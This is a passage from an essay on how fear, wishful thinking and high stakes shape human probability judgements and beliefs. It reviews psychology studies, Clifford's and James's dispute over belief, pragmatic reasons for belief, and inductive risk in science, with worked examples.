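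The fourth study tested whether liberals react the same way to crime. According to a Bangor Daily News column, *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), liberals expressed much more concern about violence by intruders when they read that gun control would reduce it than when they read that gun control would increase it. So this kind of scepticism isn't limited to conservatives or to the climate.

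The 33-point difference among Republicans is suspiciously large. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between the parties. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because agreement with one statement about temperature may be easier to change than general attitudes to the environment. Some Republicans may also have disagreed with the statement to object to regulation, without having a view on the 3.2-degree figure. Solution aversion may well be real, but it would be unwise to rely on the size of the original effect.

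If fearing an outcome does make people judge it less likely, fear could affect judgements of feasibility in much the same way. Someone who dreads the restrictions that a dangerous new technology would bring might decide too quickly that nobody can build it.

### Giving a high estimate to be safe

There is also evidence for a severity effect, in which people judge an event more likely when it would do more harm. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) used a deliberately simple set-up that showed participants the objective odds. Participants still judged a controllable event more likely when it would be extremely bad than when it would be fairly neutral.

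Harris and colleagues explain it by the consequences of being wrong. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance that a dam will leak this winter is between 10 and 20 per cent, with every value equally plausible, and the town wants a single figure. If erring in either direction is equally bad, she should say 15. But a figure that is too low may lead the town to skip repairs, while one that is too high may only lead to an unnecessary inspection. Suppose each point too low is four times as bad as each point too high. Then her best answer is the figure with a 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent, chance of not being too low, which is 18.

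On this explanation, the severity of an event affects the number people give without distorting what they believe. The engineer can say 18 per cent without being frightened or changing her mind about the dam. Similar reasoning applies to deciding when to act if one mistake would be worse than the other. But if the town takes her 18 per cent as a plain estimate and multiplies it by the cost of a leak, it will count the severity of the leak twice.

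This explanation requires people to be at least slightly unsure of the right figure, since adjusting a figure they know exactly can only make it less accurate. It also requires that they can act on the estimate. If nobody can do anything about an event, there is much less reason to prefer an estimate that is too high, so the severity effect should shrink or disappear. The explanation therefore can't account for someone who loses sleep over a remote danger he can do nothing about.

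### Mistaking arousal for likelihood

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed one explanation for both optimism and pessimism. People become aroused when they have a stake in an outcome, whether they want it or dread it, and they mistake their arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. On this theory, a soccer fan's pounding heart could make either victory or defeat seem likely, depending on which he is thinking about.

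In the first of four studies, Vosgerau found that arousal raised people's likelihood judgements. In the second, he traced the increase to arousal from having a stake in the outcome. People made the same mistake with both desirable and undesirable events in the third study, and soccer fans showed both optimism and pessimism in the fourth. He concluded that wishful thinking might be less common than psychologists had believed, and that pessimism might be just as common.

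The theory has not held up, although it would explain the nervous passenger. In *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, de Molière and Harris (2016) tried both to repeat the original work and to test the idea in new ways. They could not reproduce Vosgerau's results, and when they combined the evidence statistically, it favoured there being no effect. Harris was not a neutral party, because he had helped to devise the rival explanation based on the consequences of being wrong, but the failed replications are still a serious problem for the theory.

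### Disliked technologies

*A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found in surveys that people tend to rate a technology they consider very risky as low in benefit, and one they consider safe as high in benefit. We might expect the opposite, because society has little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. The pattern depended on people's overall evaluation of the technology. People who like a technology tend to think it both more beneficial and less risky.

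People judge both the risks and the benefits of something by whether it feels good or bad, instead of working them out separately. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, "affect" being their word for such a feeling.

Some technologies really are both safe and useful, so the ratings alone can't show that feelings are responsible. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues therefore had some people give their ratings under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis and more for feeling (*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, 2000). As they expected, the link between high risk and low benefit became stronger. A second experiment gave people information designed to make them feel better or worse about a technology. Slovic, Finucane and Alhakami report in *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making* (2009) that it confirmed their hypothesis about the role of feeling. For example,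 someone who learns that a power station produces cheap electricity has learned nothing about its safety, but may think it safer because she now likes it more.

These studies are weaker evidence about probability than they may seem, because people who rate something "high risk" could mean either the chance of harm or the expected harm. Someone might rate nuclear power as very risky because an accident would be terrible, while agreeing with everyone else about how often accidents happen.

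The heuristic could also affect judgements of feasibility in two directions at once. A person who hates a proposed weapon may overestimate the harm it would do and underestimate how well it would work. That combination would be odd if the weapon can do harm only by working.

### Fear without a changed probability

People can react strongly to a danger without thinking it likely. A man who takes the train because he is afraid of flying may accept that a crash is extremely unlikely. Researchers use the term "probability neglect" for responding to how bad an outcome is while paying little attention to how likely it is.

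Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, compared outcomes that stir strong feelings with outcomes that don't. When people were certain to get the prize they chose, they preferred the less emotional one, such as cash, but when they had only a small chance of winning, they preferred the more emotional one, such as a kiss from a film star. In another experiment, people said how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of 20 dollars or a possible electric shock. For the loss, the typical answer was 1 dollar if the chance was 1 per cent and 18 dollars if it was 99 per cent. For the shock, the typical answers were 7 dollars and 10 dollars.

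The experimenters had stated the chances, so a person could be willing to pay 7 dollars to avoid the unlikely shock without believing it was more than 1 per cent likely. Rottenstreich and Hsee explain the result by the weight people give to a probability when they choose. For emotional outcomes, that weight changes a lot when the outcome goes from impossible to possible, or from nearly certain to certain, but changes little in between, so a frightened person responds to the possibility of a shock and doesn't much care whether the chance is 1 per cent or 30.

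*Valuing Money and Things* offers a possible explanation that doesn't depend on emotion. Money comes in numbers, while other things usually don't. People can easily work out roughly what a 1 per cent chance of losing 20 dollars is worth, but there is no obvious way to multiply a shock by 1 per cent. The paper reports that people tend to be less sensitive to probability when the outcome isn't money. If this explanation is right, people would also neglect probability with things that don't frighten them.

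People's choices are a poor guide to what they think is likely. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) found that when people learned about a rare event from experience, they overestimated how often it happened but gave it too little weight in their choices. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) suggests more generally that emotions affect decisions about risk in ways that theories based on calculation leave out.

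Probability neglect matters for public policy even if nobody's estimate is wrong. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that people facing a frightening risk often exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures, which leads to harmful overreactions. A campaigner who demands a costly precaution against a one-in-a-million disaster may have the probability right. Better statistics would then change nothing, because her mistake, if she has made one, is giving too much weight to a very small chance.

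### Which way fear is likely to push

The effect of fear may depend on whether people can do anything about the danger. In the shock experiment, participants could only wait, so they had little to gain by expecting the worst. The event in Harris and colleagues' study was controllable, so underestimating its likelihood could have done real damage. But the studies also differed in how clear the evidence was, which could explain their different results instead. Engelmann and colleagues suggest an experiment in which participants could pay to avert the outcome, which would help show whether control matters.

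The best-supported of these results is that threats lower judged likelihood. This happened with both shocks and losses, in three kinds of visual task, and again in a repeat of the shock experiment with 50 people. But one group of researchers ran all of these experiments, which tested people's judgements of what they had just seen, not their predictions about events years away. The severity effect has a good explanation, but it implies that people's beliefs about how likely the outcome is may not have changed at all.

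Some apparent effects of fear may have nothing to do with fear. Surveys often ask people whether they are more or less likely than the average person to suffer some misfortune. *Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)* suggests that people answer by thinking about their own chances and largely forgetting the average person's. Few people expect to get a rare disease, so most say they are less likely than average to get one, which looks like denial. When a misfortune is common, the same habit makes people pessimistic, and they say they are more likely than average to suffer it. The most frightening events are often rare, so these surveys would tend to make people look complacent about them even if fear had no effect on their estimates.

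Fear of a possible catastrophe several decades away can lead people to judge it either too unlikely or too likely. The evidence is usually ambiguous, which makes it easier for frightened people to reassure themselves. But if there is still time to prevent the catastrophe, underestimating its likelihood could do much more harm than overestimating it, so cautious people have a reason to give a high figure. We therefore can't tell whether someone's estimate is too high or too low just from knowing that she is afraid.

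## Can the benefits of a belief be a reason to hold it?

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford imagines a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. He wonders whether to have it overhauled, which would be expensive, and the doubt makes him unhappy. So he tells himself that it has come through many voyages and storms, trusts Providence to look after the families on board, and stops suspecting the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

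The shipowner in Clifford's example judged the voyage feasible partly because he wanted to avoid a repair bill. He had some evidence, since a ship that has survived many storms may well survive another, but he dwelt on that and put the contrary evidence out of his mind. Clifford, who had survived a shipwreck himself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Belief*, 2010), holds the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity does not excuse him, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

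Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely. He says the owner is still just as guilty, because guilt depends on how the owner came by his belief, not on whether it was true. This makes good sense for judgements about chances. Suppose that 19 out of 20 ships in this condition complete the crossing. An owner who never inspects them will usually be right that a ship will arrive, but one shipload in twenty will still drown. One safe arrival is therefore very weak evidence that he judged the risk well.

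From such cases Clifford draws his principle: "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

One might object that the owner was wrong to send the ship, but not to believe it was sound. An owner can be certain that his ship is sound and still have it examined, out of duty to the passengers. Clifford agrees that he should have it examined, but adds that nobody who already holds a belief, or wants to hold it, can investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. The experiments on desirability bias only partly support this claim, since wishes had little effect on predictions when the evidence was clear.

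Clifford also applies the principle to beliefs that seem harmless. A thief may take money that its owner never misses, but he makes himself dishonest, and a society of such people becomes a den of thieves. Similarly, Clifford thinks, anyone who believes things because they are pleasant becomes credulous and encourages others to lie to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments for Believing in God* (2004) points out that this is itself an argument from the practical effects of believing. It is therefore weakest where those effects are smallest, as when a dying man takes comfort in a belief he never mentions to anyone.

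### James's conditions

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that hope and other feelings may sometimes settle what we believe, and in some cases must. He limited this to what he called a genuine option, a choice between two hypotheses that meets three conditions:

- It is live, meaning that both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities.
- It is forced, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing. "Take your umbrella or go without it" is not forced, because you can stay at home. "Accept this truth or go without it" is.
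- It is momentous, meaning that the chance is unique, the stakes are high and the choice is irreversible. If any of these is missing, James calls the option trivial. James's example is an invitation to join a North Pole expedition.

The evidence must also be unable to settle the matter.

James begins with two aims we have, to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. They can conflict, since a person who believed nothing would make no mistakes but would also know nothing. James thinks that Clifford puts avoiding error first because he is afraid of being duped, and that this fear is as much a feeling as hope is. He sees no proof that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear". In religion, his main concern, someone who waits for better evidence loses the benefits of faith just as surely as someone who rejects it.

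The philosopher John Hick complained that James's argument amounts to a licence for wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the complaint unfair, because James allows people to believe something out of hope only where the evidence leaves the question open. His argument would not justify a shipowner in believing that his ship was safe when he could have sent for an inspector.

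### Could a forecast about a technology qualify?

Suppose an engineer has until Friday to decide whether to leave her job and help build a fusion power station. She thinks the design may or may not work. The stakes are high, no such offer will come again, and she cannot get her job back if she leaves. Her choice about the job is live, forced and momentous. But whether the design will work is a separate question, and she does not have to answer it by Friday. She can suspend judgement, or hold a credence of 0.3 and join anyway because success would be worth so much.

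James might not accept this separation, because he measures belief by willingness to act and says that willingness to act irrevocably amounts in practice to belief. But people often act on possibilities they think unlikely, as the householder with the paintings would if she bought a flood barrier. Clifford similarly says that it is often our duty to act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak for belief, because acting gives us the evidence we lack.

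James's claim that the doubter loses as much as the disbeliever is also weaker when the doubter has a middling credence. On his account, the religious doubter misses a good that only believers have. The engineer whose credence is 0.3 misses no such good, except perhaps some excitement, unless being more confident would make the project more likely to succeed.

It is less clear whether such a forecast meets the condition about evidence. James speaks of an option that cannot "by its nature" be decided on intellectual grounds, whereas tests will presumably show in time whether the design works. A looser reading, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that the evidence is lacking now. Many long-range forecasts would meet that requirement, but they would still not be forced options.

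James says that questions about nature are almost never forced or momentous, and that the wise attitude to them is to keep weighing the reasons on both sides. He asks what difference it makes to most of us whether we have a theory of X-rays. But he does give desire a role in research. He thinks that a person with no interest in the result makes a hopeless investigator, and that the best investigator is eager for one answer and equally nervous of being deceived. An engineer's wish for fusion power may therefore make her better at looking for a workable design, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

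### A patient who would like to believe 80 per cent

Clifford and James mostly write as though people either believe something or don't, but the same dispute arises over degrees of confidence. Suppose a hospital's good records show that 20 per cent of people in a patient's condition recover. The patient would sleep better and enjoy his days more if he thought his chance was 80 per cent, but his confidence has no effect on the illness. Is the comfort a reason for him to believe the higher figure?

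Evidentialists say that the benefits of a belief cannot be a reason to hold it. When the patient asks himself "Will I recover?", he can look at his scans and at what happened to similar patients. The fact that he would sleep better if he thought so does not help answer the question. Asking whether he should believe that he will recover doesn't help either, because he would ordinarily answer that by asking again whether he will. Philosophers call this feature of belief transparency. *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* (Reisner 2016) gives the example of someone deciding whether to believe that kale is healthier than suet, who thinks about kale and suet, not about the belief.

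In *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, Hieronymi (2005) uses this to explain what is wrong with benefits as reasons. Many philosophers define a reason as anything that counts in favour of an action or attitude. By that definition, the patient's comfort is a reason, since it plainly counts in favour of his believing 80 per cent. Hieronymi thinks this definition is wrong and proposes that a reason is something that bears on a question.

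In her example, a mob will kill a man unless he testifies convincingly that the butler is guilty. He is such a terrible liar that he can save himself only by believing it. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether the butler did it, while the threat bears on whether it would be good to believe that he did. If the man finds the evidence about revenge convincing and settles the first question, he thereby believes that the butler is guilty. If he finds the threat convincing, he concludes only that it would be good to believe the butler guilty, and he may still think him innocent. Considerations like the threat are the wrong kind of reason for the belief.

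A patient can be fully convinced that an 80 per cent credence in his recovery would do him good, and still think his chance is 20 per cent. By contrast, as Hieronymi notes, a person can suppose something because it would advance an argument, or imagine something because somebody asked him to. So the patient can picture himself well simply because he enjoys it, though picturing recovery is different from expecting it.

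Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, reaches a similar verdict by comparing beliefs with actions. We call someone irrational if he does something that will foreseeably defeat his own aims. But an athlete with overwhelming evidence that she will do badly is rational to expect it, even if the expectation makes her do worse.

### Arguments for pragmatism

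A pragmatist about belief thinks that the comfort can be a real reason to believe, which the patient must weigh against others. *The Ethics of Belief* (Basu 2023) summarises Susanna Rinard's view that we should judge beliefs by the same standard as everything else. On her view, a person should hold whichever available belief has the highest expected value, even with no evidence for it. Rinard calls this equal treatment and argues that it is simpler than one standard for actions and another for beliefs. The patient should therefore, on this view, believe 80 per cent if that would be best for him overall.

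Reisner attacks the evidentialist's arguments one at a time. An older argument is that the patient cannot believe the 80 per cent figure merely because believing it would be pleasant, so he can have no reason to. Reisner replies that this depends on what "can" means. If it means "can at will", people cannot believe what their evidence supports at will either, and by the same argument nobody has reasons to believe anything. If it includes what hypnosis or a knock on the head might bring about, the patient can believe the figure.

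Reisner does not think that transparency settles the matter either. People facing death sometimes reason that obliteration would be too terrible to contemplate, and conclude that they will be reincarnated. This argument from consequences shows that people do sometimes answer "Is it so?" by citing how bad the alternative would be. Reisner argues that an evidentialist who calls this bad reasoning is assuming that only evidence may settle what we believe, which is what the evidentialist was supposed to prove.

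This is a fair point against anyone who claims that people never reason in this way, but it does less to show that the reasoning is good. Reisner suggests that evidence may not always be the right basis for answering a question, and imagines a man who asks a friend whether his expensive new painting is tasteful. The friend may have good reason to say yes to spare his feelings, but she can say it while believing that the painting is hideous.

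One of Reisner's arguments is against evidentialists who say that a belief's benefits are reasons to do something else, such as cause oneself to have the belief or want to have it. He imagines a demon who will do something terrible unless you believe a claim that all your evidence is against. You already believe it, but you did nothing to cause the belief and have no desire to hold it. If you had caused it, the demon would strike anyway. Your belief prevents a disaster, yet the evidentialist cannot praise you for following your evidence, for doing what you had reason to do or for wanting what you had reason to want. Reisner finds it odd to say that you are in no way as you ought to be.

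The equivalent in the hospital case is a patient who misread his notes, believes the figure is 80 per cent and sleeps soundly. An evidentialist can admit that he is lucky. We can say that it is good for someone to be tall without saying that he has a reason to be tall, and perhaps it is good for the patient to be mistaken in the same way. Intuitions differ on whether this is a satisfying thing to say about a person whose false belief saves the world.

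Reisner also describes cases in which love or friendship seems to require belief against the evidence. Two social statisticians who marry know the divorce rate and have no reason to think they are exceptions. Yet each promises to stay for life, and on many accounts a sincere promise requires believing that one will keep it. According to Sarah Stroud, a good friend discounts evidence of a friend's disloyalty because doing so is part of friendship, not because she has better information. These cases may be the most persuasive for pragmatism, since few people want a spouse or friend who sticks to base rates. But the statisticians are partly deciding what will happen to their marriage, whereas the patient cannot decide the course of his illness.

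Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, argues against the pragmatist view that a belief's benefits can be reasons to hold it, on the grounds that the norms for belief differ from the norms for action. A driver with equally strong reasons for two routes home may take either, but a person with equally strong evidence for and against a claim should suspend judgement. It is also hard to see how evidence and comfort could combine. If the evidence supports 20 per cent confidence in a claim and 80 per cent would be most comforting, a compromise at 50 would be badly inaccurate without being as comforting as possible.

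Reisner concludes that pragmatic reasons for belief are at least possible, but doesn't claim to have proved that they exist. Evidentialists have not shown that there are none.

### Bringing the belief about

Still, the two sides can give the patient much the same advice. Causing a belief is an action, and evidentialists can judge actions by their consequences. Kelly accepts that it might be rational to cause oneself to hold an irrational belief. If a harmless pill would make the patient believe the figure of 80 per cent, an evidentialist could tell him to take it but would still call the resulting belief irrational, whereas a pragmatist could call it reasonable. Clifford would object to the pill as well as the belief, because the patient would be doing deliberately what the shipowner did.

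No such pill exists, but there are slower methods. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that belief in God is a good bet however small the chance that God exists, since the possible reward is infinite. He advised people who could not believe at will to take holy water and have masses said until belief came. Kelly quotes other suggestions, such as keeping the company of believers, attending only to favourable evidence, and hypnotism.

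Kelly also describes ways to reach a wanted belief without self-deception. A parent kept awake by worry about a child's journey can phone to check. She calls because she wants to believe that the child is safe, but her resulting belief rests on good evidence. A person could go further and investigate only when the present evidence points to an unwelcome conclusion. Kelly argues that such a person could be perfectly rational at every moment and still end up with happier beliefs than other people. Clifford would surely have disapproved, since he condemned anyone who avoids books that might disturb his opinions.

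The patient could try this by asking for another test. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who will recover get a good result, and so do 20 per cent of those who won't. By the usual rule for updating, a good result would raise his credence from 20 to 50 per cent, and a bad one would lower it to about 6. His chance of a good result is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so his expected credence after the test is:

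0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.06 ≈ 0.20

This is where he started, apart from rounding. If he responds properly to evidence, he can give himself a chance of better news, but he cannot expect the news to be better on average. To be sure of reaching 80 per cent, he would have to ignore or misread some results, and his belief would then not be rational by Kelly's standard.

### Decisions that rely on the belief

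Believing that his chance of recovery is 80 per cent comforts the patient, but it also affects his decisions. Suppose he wants to visit his brother abroad. A visit now, while he is ill, will be worth 4 on some scale of value. A later visit will be worth 10 if he recovers and nothing if he doesn't. With a credence of 0.2 in recovery, waiting is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so he should go now. With a credence of 0.8, waiting seems to be worth 8, so he will wait, and give up a visit worth 4 for a prospect really worth 2.

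An evidentialist will tell him to plan with the 20 per cent figure. A pragmatist should also count the loss, because equal treatment means counting everything the belief leads to. If the comfort is worth more than 2, and no other decision depends on the belief, he may do better to believe the figure is 80 per cent, even though this will spoil the visit. If the comfort is worth less than 2, he should not believe it, by the pragmatist's own standard. Planning as though he will recover, without believing it, may have different drawbacks.

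He can work this out only with the 20 per cent figure. By the 80 per cent figure, waiting is the better plan and the belief seems to do him no harm. So even a pragmatist needs an honest estimate before deciding whether to give that estimate up, and someone who has given it up will find it hard to notice when the belief becomes too harmful. He may face a new decision, such as whether to arrange for somebody to look after his children, and he will make it with the wrong figure.

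That decision would also affect other people. The shipowner got peace of mind and the insurance money, while the emigrants bore the risk. A pragmatist who counts everyone's interests can therefore condemn his belief as firmly as Clifford does, because the owner's peace of mind is not worth the emigrants' lives. Only a pragmatist who considered the owner's interests alone might approve of it.

### What other people can learn from the belief

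Suppose that pragmatism is right, that the patient has no important decisions to make, and that his comfort fully justifies his belief that he has an 80 per cent chance of recovery. His sister asks about his chances, and he sincerely tells her that he will probably recover. Should she become more confident?

If she knows he adopted the belief for comfort, she should not raise her odds that he will recover. He would have adopted it whether or not he was going to recover, because the comfort is the same in both cases. The ratio in the updating rule is therefore 1, and her odds stay at 1 to 4. If he had been reporting a favourable scan, the ratio would have been higher and she would have had reason to raise her odds.

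Unlike the patient's comfort, Pascal's reward comes to believers only if God exists. But the size of the reward is no more evidence that God exists than the value of the householder's paintings was evidence of a flood.

Clifford says we should accept what other people tell us only if we have reasonable grounds to think that they know the matter and are telling the truth as far as they know it. The patient and the shipowner both meet the second condition but not the first. An emigrant who asked the shipowner whether the ship was safe would have received an honest assurance from a man with long experience of ships. The emigrant would have done better to ask when anyone had last looked at the hull.

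## Do high stakes change how much evidence is needed?

If 19 out of 20 ships in poor condition complete the crossing, Clifford's shipowner would be right to expect a safe voyage but still should not send the emigrants on it. The same odds would be good enough for someone betting a shilling on the ship's arrival. So the stakes affect how much evidence a person needs before acting. It is less obvious whether they should also affect what the person believes.

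### The action threshold

Suppose a school caretaker notices a faint smell that might be gas. If he evacuates the school and there is no leak, the children lose a morning's lessons. Call that cost C1. If there is a leak and he does nothing, people may die. Call that cost C2. Let p be his credence that there is a leak. Evacuating is a mistake only if there is no leak, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C2. He should evacuate when

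p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which is the same as

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a needless evacuation counts as a loss of 1 and doing nothing during a leak as a loss of 99, this threshold is 1 per cent. If his credence in a leak is 3 per cent, the expected loss is 0.97 from evacuating and 2.97 from doing nothing, so he should evacuate. If a teacher asks him on the playing field whether he thinks there is a leak, his honest answer is still "probably not".

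C2 is the extra loss from having failed to act, not the whole loss. If the river floods and the householder with 10,000 pounds' worth of goods in her cellar has not bought the 150-pound barrier, she is 9,850 pounds worse off than if she had. Her threshold is therefore 150 / (150 + 9,850), or 1.5 per cent, just below her credence of 2 per cent. If the barrier stopped only half of all floods, her threshold would double to 3 per cent and she should not buy it. She therefore needs to know how well the barrier works as well as how bad a flood would be.

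The threshold also determines how much evidence a person needs. Suppose the caretaker's credence in a leak was one in a thousand before he noticed the smell, or odds of 1 to 999. To reach odds of 1 to 99, he needs evidence that is about ten times as likely if there is a leak as if there isn't. If the two mistakes were equally bad, he would need evidence that is 999 times as likely. A faint smell is equally good evidence of a leak in both cases, but it might well meet the first standard and would hardly meet the second.

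High stakes can also make it worth collecting more evidence. With costs of 1 and 99 and a credence of 3 per cent, an instant and perfectly reliable gas detector would reduce the caretaker's expected cost by 0.97. If missing a leak cost only 2, he would do nothing, at an expected cost of 0.06, so the detector could save him at most 0.06.

A hoped-for benefit can justify an attempt in the same way. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, cites Plato's Meno, who doubts that anyone can find out what he doesn't already know. Socrates replies that people will be better and braver if they think they ought to inquire. Jeffrey takes this as an argument about expected value. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, it makes sense to look even when the chance of success is only 0.001. He adds that "faith" in such arguments, including Pascal's,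 means commitment to a course of action, not intellectual acceptance of a claim.

### Accepting a hypothesis

Scientists often say that a drug is safe without giving a probability. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this requires a value judgement. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

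Richard Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Suppose, using invented numbers, that wrongly accepting the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, and that wrongly accepting the buckles is 4 times as bad as wrongly rejecting them. To minimise expected harm, a scientist should accept the drug only if the probability that it is safe is above 99.9 per cent, but should accept the buckles if the probability that they are sound is above 80 per cent. The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

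Rudner thought it would be instructive to know what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that several physicists realised before the 1945 test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe investigated and found the probability infinitesimally small. He could calculate that probability using physics, but he could not determine from physics alone what chance of destroying the world was acceptable.

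Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a test on a sample makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet to give the vaccine to a pet monkey, but not for a doctor to give it to a child. Whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, her decision would then be wrong for one of them. The strictest standard anyone might need would be too strict for everyone else. She should instead give both of them the probability and let them apply their own thresholds.

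Rudner had tried to answer this in advance. He wrote that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is p, and so still has to make a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others. He still counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the fact that physics books list Maxwell's equations without giving a degree of confidence in them.

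Rudner's argument seems to confuse having a credence with accepting a claim about that credence. In another of Jeffrey's examples, someone is willing to bet at odds of up to 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake will hold a skater. His willingness to bet shows how confident he is, and he need not have accepted any hypothesis about his own confidence. But a scientist who publishes a probability might have miscalculated it, and how long she should spend checking depends on what people will use it for.

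In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. An adviser may have only a rough sense of how probable something is, yet have to report it on a form as either "likely" or "very likely". If she hesitates between them, it is hard to see how she could choose without considering which mistake would do more harm.

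### Choices made before anyone reports a probability

Jeffrey's proposal works best if scientists can arrive at a probability without making value judgements. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that often they can't. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave rats one of three doses for two years and compared their livers with those of untreated rats.

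Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the paper industry's request in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify some of the slides, so they voted and treated four votes out of seven as a consensus.

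A pathologist who classes every borderline slide as non-cancerous will make dioxin look less dangerous than it is, and regulators may then protect the public too little. If she classes them all as cancerous, regulators may impose needless costs on industry. The 1990 review led the state of Maine to relax its rules. Hiding which rats received which dose would normally help, because the pathologist's errors would then be spread evenly across the groups. It could not work completely in this study, because the two higher doses caused liver damage that was visible on the slides, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups.

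Toxicologists also have to choose what to infer about low doses. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the untreated rats. Some toxicologists infer from this that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose. But there were only 50 female rats at each dose, so the study could not have detected the lowest dose giving cancer to an extra 1 per cent of them, which is half a rat on average. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose have permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries, such as the United States, that assumed no dose was safe.

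Even testing whether a difference is "significant" involves a choice, because a stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a larger or better study can reduce both kinds of error, and such studies can be expensive. A two-year study of 200 rats cost about 3 million dollars.

Douglas argues that scientists often can't estimate how uncertain each choice is, so they can't include that uncertainty in the final probability. For example, researchers who study causes of death rely on death certificates, and nobody knows how often these are wrong about rare cancers. She also repeats Rudner's point that an estimate of uncertainty may itself be mistaken, so someone has to judge whether it is good enough. She writes that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics never addressed this, although Jeffrey did briefly.

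Her practical point is strong, but it doesn't follow that a pathologist should lean towards whichever error she thinks less harmful. The pathologist could report the borderline slides as borderline, or publish two counts, one for each way of classifying them. If she leans towards "cancerous" to protect the public, and the regulator then adds a safety margin for the same reason, they have counted the harm twice, as the town might with the engineer's deliberately high estimate for the dam. A regulator who doesn't know she leaned can't correct for it. Similarly, an engineer who dreads a new weapon might count every doubtful test as a success, to be safe, and a minister might then take her report that the weapon is feasible as a plain finding about physics.

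### The wishful thinking objection

Scientists whose values affect how they read their evidence may see what they want to see. *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (Anderson, 2004) considers this objection, which critics have raised against feminist research. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz worried about wishful thinking, and the philosopher Susan Haack feared that researchers with political commitments would reject any evidence against the conclusion they preferred.

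Anderson argues that feminists' belief that women ought to be free from rape and poverty gives them no motive to believe that women already are. If anything, it makes them quicker to notice when women are not. If they are tempted at all, it is to believe facts that support their programme, for example that women are as able to lead as men. This suggests that wishful thinking is a greater danger for judgements of feasibility than for judgements about the present. Someone who wants to abolish poverty has more motive to believe that governments could end it than to believe that it has already gone.

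Anderson argues that the real danger is dogmatism, or holding a belief whatever the evidence. People can hold their values without being dogmatic about them, as many committed Communists in Eastern Europe showed when they changed their minds after living under Communism. She considers the influence of values on research legitimate as long as they do not "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". Values may affect which questions researchers ask and which kinds of evidence they look for. She notes that even defenders of value-free science allow values to help determine how certain people must be of a theory before they act on it.

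Anderson's main example is research on divorce. The psychologist Judith Wallerstein thought of divorce as a trauma and looked for lasting damage. Abigail Stewart and her colleagues, who were feminists, thought it might also be an opportunity for personal growth, so they followed families over time and asked people how they felt about the changes in their lives. Anderson considers both approaches legitimate, because looking for damage or growth does not guarantee finding it. She criticises Wallerstein instead for drawing her sample from a clinic, where people who were coping well with divorce were unlikely to appear. Stewart's team found families through court records.

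In the study by Stewart's team, 70 per cent of the women thought their personalities had improved since the divorce. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who have made a painful and irreversible decision have a motive to think well of the results. Asking the question was legitimate by Anderson's standard, but a favourable answer still needs some independent support.

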